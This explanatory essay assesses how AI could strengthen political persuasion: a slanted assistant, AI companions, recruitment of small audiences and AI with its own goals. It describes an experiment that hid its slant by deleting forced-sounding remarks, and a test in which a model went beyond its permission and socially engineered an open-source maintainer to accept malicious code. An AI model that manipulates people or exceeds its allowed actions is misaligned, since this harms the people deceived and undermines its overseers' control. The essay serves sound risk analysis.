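Romania's 2024 presidential election shows that institutions may respond drastically to interference before anyone knows what it achieved. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round with 23% of the vote. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents about a TikTok campaign for Georgescu. They described some 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, and payments to influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The released documents suggested that a foreign state was involved but did not prove it. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election.

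The court's reasons included undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI. The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed, and nobody has established the number since. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so TikTok would have had to win him a great many votes to put him in the run-off. But only 2,740 votes separated second place from third, so a tiny effect could have decided whom he would face. The campaign's origin also became less clear later in December, when the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, part of the governing coalition, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

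The annulment is defensible even without evidence that the campaign persuaded voters. Secret funding is illegal whether or not it works, and a study of persuasion would have taken months, while the judges had two days. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, accepted in January 2025 that courts may sometimes annul an election over online campaigning, but said they should not do so on classified intelligence alone.

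The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025. George Simion, another far-right candidate, led the first round with 41%, compared with the 37% he and Georgescu had won together the previous November, and then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan. That small rise could have had many causes. If somebody in Moscow wanted Romanians to doubt their elections, the annulment may well have done more to create that doubt than the TikTok videos did, but nobody has measured that either.

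## Which uses of AI could make persuasion much stronger?

Most covert campaigns fail to find an audience, and using AI to write better posts doesn't change that. Some uses of AI could avoid this problem, either because people already talk to the system every day or because the operator needs to convince only a few people. An AI system might also try to persuade people for its own purposes. As far as anyone knows, none of these has yet changed public opinion on a large scale. The evidence for them ranges from a large field experiment to arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

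### Control of a widely used assistant

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics such as baseball or sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* uses the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer what millions of its users believe. The claims reached people without any advertising or recruitment, but they failed as covert persuasion because they were so obviously out of place. The episode also doesn't show whether the claims convinced anyone.

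An AI assistant's owner who wanted to avoid notice would wait for users to raise politics. Influencing users this way could decide an election only if many people consulted the assistant before voting and its answers changed enough of their votes.

People consult AI assistants about elections far more often when an election is near. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. Six weeks later, on Election Day, about 10% of conversations were political and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The primaries had a similar but much smaller effect. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political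 Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that voted in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about a fifth. All these figures are for Claude, which many people use for work or school, and users of other assistants may behave differently.

Even at the Election Day rate, conversations with an assistant would probably not decide an ordinary race. In the earlier hypothetical election, 2 million of 5 million voters used the same assistant, and 12,500 switches would have changed the result. If each user had one conversation on Election Day and 5% of those were about the election, those 100,000 conversations would have to move votes by an average of 12.5 percentage points. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a conversation gained a candidate about 2 points at most in the United States and about 7 in Canada. A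 referendum on an unfamiliar subject would be easier to sway if a slanted answer worked as well as the conversation about universal basic income (UBI), which had a 21-point effect. Conversations in the days before the vote would add to the total, but many people only ask practical questions, such as how to register, and the answers offer little opportunity to persuade them.

Few people ask an assistant how to vote. In the September sample, only about one in fifty election conversations was a request for a recommendation. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations in April and May ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Campaigns also persuade people most easily in contests like these.

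The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the final round of Los Angeles's mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt was eliminated. Nothing suggests that the advice was biased. But someone choosing between two acceptable candidates is in much the same position as the shoppers who let a chatbot sell them a sponsored book. A chatbot's owner who preferred one candidate could influence that choice without contradicting anything the voter believed.

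An owner could also retrain the assistant or change which sources it searches and cites. The stealth experiment didn't test either change. Users might find slanted sources harder to resist, because every statement could be accurate and link to a respectable source. The assistant could also describe one candidate's most popular promise and the other's least popular vote. We should worry much more if a similar experiment with slanted sources found an effect several times as large. A study that found no effect in local races, where people do ask for help, would be reassuring.

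### Audits, lost users and governments

Auditors could expose a company that slants its assistant, but the company could use AI to make the slant less obvious. In the stealth experiment, a second model judged whether each remark about UBI sounded natural or forced. If a forced remark came in the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. Auditors who compared hundreds of answers could still notice a slant that sounded natural. They would have more trouble detecting omissions, because they would first have to agree on what a fair answer should include.

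The company also risks losing users. In the stealth experiment, the slant put people off only slightly, but the researchers were paying them to use the assistant, so they had a reason to stay.

A company whose AI argued harder would probably lose more users. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations and generated new replies that argued openly. They scored both sets of replies with a model that predicts which answers people prefer, and the stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher. This is only a prediction of people's preferences, but it suggests that an owner must give up some persuasion to keep users. An owner who cared more about one election than about next year's revenue might accept losing users.

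Neither risk would do much to restrain a government that decides which assistants its citizens may use. If it blocks foreign products, people who notice a slant have no alternative. Researchers abroad may still be able to prove that the assistant is biased, but the government can keep most citizens from hearing about it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, reports that the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department had published plans to use AI for "thought management", including monitoring individuals' beliefs and personalising content. The essay also cites a study of 2016 data that found no automation in Chinese state propaganda, so the government may be far from carrying out such plans.

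It is hard to say how much an assistant would add to the power of a government that already controls the news. The assistant could answer questions that people would never ask in public, and record who asked them. The stealth experiment is a poor guide to this case because its participants could easily get a second opinion. Researchers would learn more from a country that suddenly blocked foreign assistants. If people who had relied on those assistants then moved towards the government's position faster than similar people who had not, that would be a strong warning.

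### Long relationships with AI companions

An AI companion gets attention by giving people a reason to come back. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine someone who watches a debate between two candidates and then messages a virtual romantic partner. The partner asks what they thought and steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that a companion's influence may be best compared to that of an opinionated spouse, which is probably much larger than a canvasser's.

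For an AI companion to make persuasion much stronger, people would have to become attached to it, and the attachment would have to make them more open to the political views it expresses. The companion would also have to bring up politics without spoiling the relationship.

There is good evidence that people become attached to AIs they talk with. In a trial by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, 2,028 British adults talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the same open model, which ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They varied the warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity (a technique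 called a steering vector) instead of giving it written instructions. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or British policy.

| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold versions (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
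| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |
| Relying on it, for instance by acting on its advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 |

At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to the AI. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical commercial model released in 2025 was nearly that warm. But people got used to the warmth. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session.

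The trial's main results cover attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, but not political opinions, even though many participants spent the month discussing policy. The result closest to persuasion is the increased belief that AI is conscious, which did not clearly appear in a separate trial where people had only one conversation. A relationship may gradually make people believe what the AI tells them. But the warm versions also simulated emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences, so the belief may have increased because people heard more apparent evidence of consciousness.

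The stealth experiment provides a little indirect evidence about trust. People who trusted the assistant before it began arguing moved 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who did not, but the difference could easily be chance. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the assistant's influence grew over the eight weeks.

Researchers also disagree about how deep these bonds are. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots but did not find proof of true attachment or addiction. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. That grief suggests a limit on political use, since an owner who suddenly gave a companion strong political opinions might destroy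 the bond, though users might not notice a gradual change.

The obvious next experiment is to repeat the trial by Kirk and colleagues with companions that argue for a policy. If the warm versions persuaded people much more than the cold ones and the effect lasted for months, persuasion by AI companions would become one of the most serious threats. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the year before the trial, most of them through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. If warmth made no difference, attachment would still matter for people's wellbeing but much less for politics.

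### Small audiences that matter

Average effects are the wrong measure when an operator needs only a few successes. A spy may need one person inside a company, and a violent group may need three recruits. If each approach has a probability *p* of success and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* approaches works is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose a human recruiter can talk to 50 people, with a 1% chance of success each time. The chance of finding at least one recruit is about 40%. An AI that is half as persuasive but can talk to 1,000 people has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. A survey of those 1,000 people would find almost no change in their average opinion.

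However, approaching more people also makes discovery more likely. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the approach, somebody will almost certainly report an operation that contacts 1,000 people. A report would ruin an attempt to recruit an official in a single ministry, because it can alert everyone there. It matters less to someone applying for jobs at 1,000 separate companies under different names.

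People are already using AI in this way. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked actors used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, and that extremist groups used it to expand recruitment. The Iranian operation that invented seven journalists also needed to convince only a few people, the editors of about a dozen outlets. None of this requires changing anyone's politics, because an employer or editor only has to believe that an applicant is real.

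Such cases show that the threat exists, but not how much AI adds to it. Spies and extremists found recruits long before chatbots. AI helps with language and lets one person keep up many conversations at once. Burtell and Woodside point out that it never gets tired or impatient, and suggest that it could have unusual influence over people whom others find difficult to talk to. That might include some potential recruits to violence. But they also note that AI is harder to trust because it has no physical presence or first-hand experience. Joining a violent group is also a much bigger step than signing a petition.

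Records from police, courts and employers could help answer this question, which surveys won't settle. It would be alarming if a growing number of convicted extremists had dealt mainly with an AI before they acted. If investigators kept finding that people did the persuading and used AI only to translate and write posts, AI's contribution would look much smaller. Companies could also compare how often applicants with false identities got through screening before and after AI became common, although they would have to allow for better detection.

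### AI systems with purposes of their own

So far, a person or government has always decided what the AI should argue for. An AI system could also start persuading people because this helps it reach some goal. This happened in the AI Security Institute's own testing in the summer of 2026, when a model that was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed. It used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, though nobody had asked it to manipulate anyone. The model was apparently trying to finish its task, which is very different from having a lasting plan of its own.

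Burtell and Woodside describe how this could harm a whole society. A system rewarded for keeping users engaged may learn to make them more predictable or more profitable. They cite a simulation in which some recommendation systems shifted simulated users' preferences, though they say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. If machines had most of the persuasive power in a society, people's beliefs might follow those of the few who run the machines, or whatever beliefs the machines had learned to reward. People would then lose some control over their own future without any system having planned it.

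*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that training a model to persuade should be easier than training it to carry out plans lasting months, because a persuasive conversation takes minutes and a developer can ask people straight afterwards whether they changed their minds. The essay calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train the reward model in the *Science* experiments, and that reward model added only 2 or 3 points to the effect of open models. Nobody knows how much more persuasive 30 million conversations would make a model. People's answers straight after a conversation are also a poor predictor of what they will believe or do later.

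The essay gives rough probabilities that three kinds of persuasive AI will become feasible at least a year before AI can carry out long-term strategic plans.

| Kind of AI | What it could do to about half of the people who use it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Become their most trusted source for at least a few days, although they know it may be lying | 15% |
| Companion | Influence their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
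| Assistant | Become their preferred adviser on questions they can't check, and filter their news | 30% |

The essay calls these numbers "very made-up", and they are best read as a ranking. It warns that persuasive AI could help a government stay in power indefinitely or divide people into groups that trust only their own systems. But it estimates that this danger is perhaps ten times smaller than the danger from the more usual scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

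### Is there a limit to how far people can be persuaded?

Sceptics reply that people may be too hard to manipulate for these uses to work. *Risks from AI persuasion* itself presents an evolutionary argument for this. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so evolution should have removed the easy ways to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The essay also mentions MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, which had little success, though it may not have been well run.

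Some of the experiments fit this view. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage came from delivering more information rather than from a new way of controlling people. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning can also make people harder to persuade.

But the evolutionary argument applies mainly to strangers. People let friends and partners influence them, usually for good reasons. In the contest with expert persuaders, participants were bad at noticing false claims, so their defences may depend more on judging the speaker than on checking the claims. Someone who has received reliable recipes and tax advice from an AI assistant for a year has good reason to trust it, and that trust could carry over to subjects where the assistant doesn't deserve it. According to the essay, an AI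 doesn't need to persuade people permanently if they trust it enough to return before the effect wears off.

There may also be a limit on how much one conversation can persuade someone, even if the total influence of a system that holds millions of conversations isn't similarly limited. Linch reserves the term "genuinely superhuman" for AI that is meaningfully better than the most gifted human persuaders in several respects, and doesn't think current systems are close. A biased assistant wouldn't need to be that good to have a large total influence. If new models stopped being more persuasive than older ones in experiments, a limit on single conversations would look more likely. The best evidence against such a limit would be an AI that could win lasting trust from people who knew it might be lying.

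### How much of each case rests on measurement

| Threat, from most to least measured | Measured or documented | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| A company's biased assistant | How often people ask about elections, and the effect of a hidden instruction over eight weeks | The effect of slanted sources or training, and any effect on real votes |
| Small audiences | Cases of false identities and AI-assisted recruitment | How often attempts succeed, and how much AI adds |
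| Companions | Attachment over four weeks | Any effect on political views |
| AI with its own purposes | An attempt at social engineering during a test | Lasting goals, and influence over a whole society |

Using AI to target small audiences ranks above AI companions because state-linked operators have already obtained jobs with AI-assisted identities, while no study has shown a companion changing anyone's politics. The trial of companions is, however, better research than any report of a fake job applicant. A state-run assistant in a closed market would rank near companions, because the American experiment provides little evidence about people who have no alternative assistant.

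The ranking does not measure how bad each outcome would be. The biased assistant comes first partly because it is the easiest to study, though the effect researchers measured was small. The argument about AI with its own purposes has the least evidence, but it concerns the largest possible harm and future systems that nobody can test yet.
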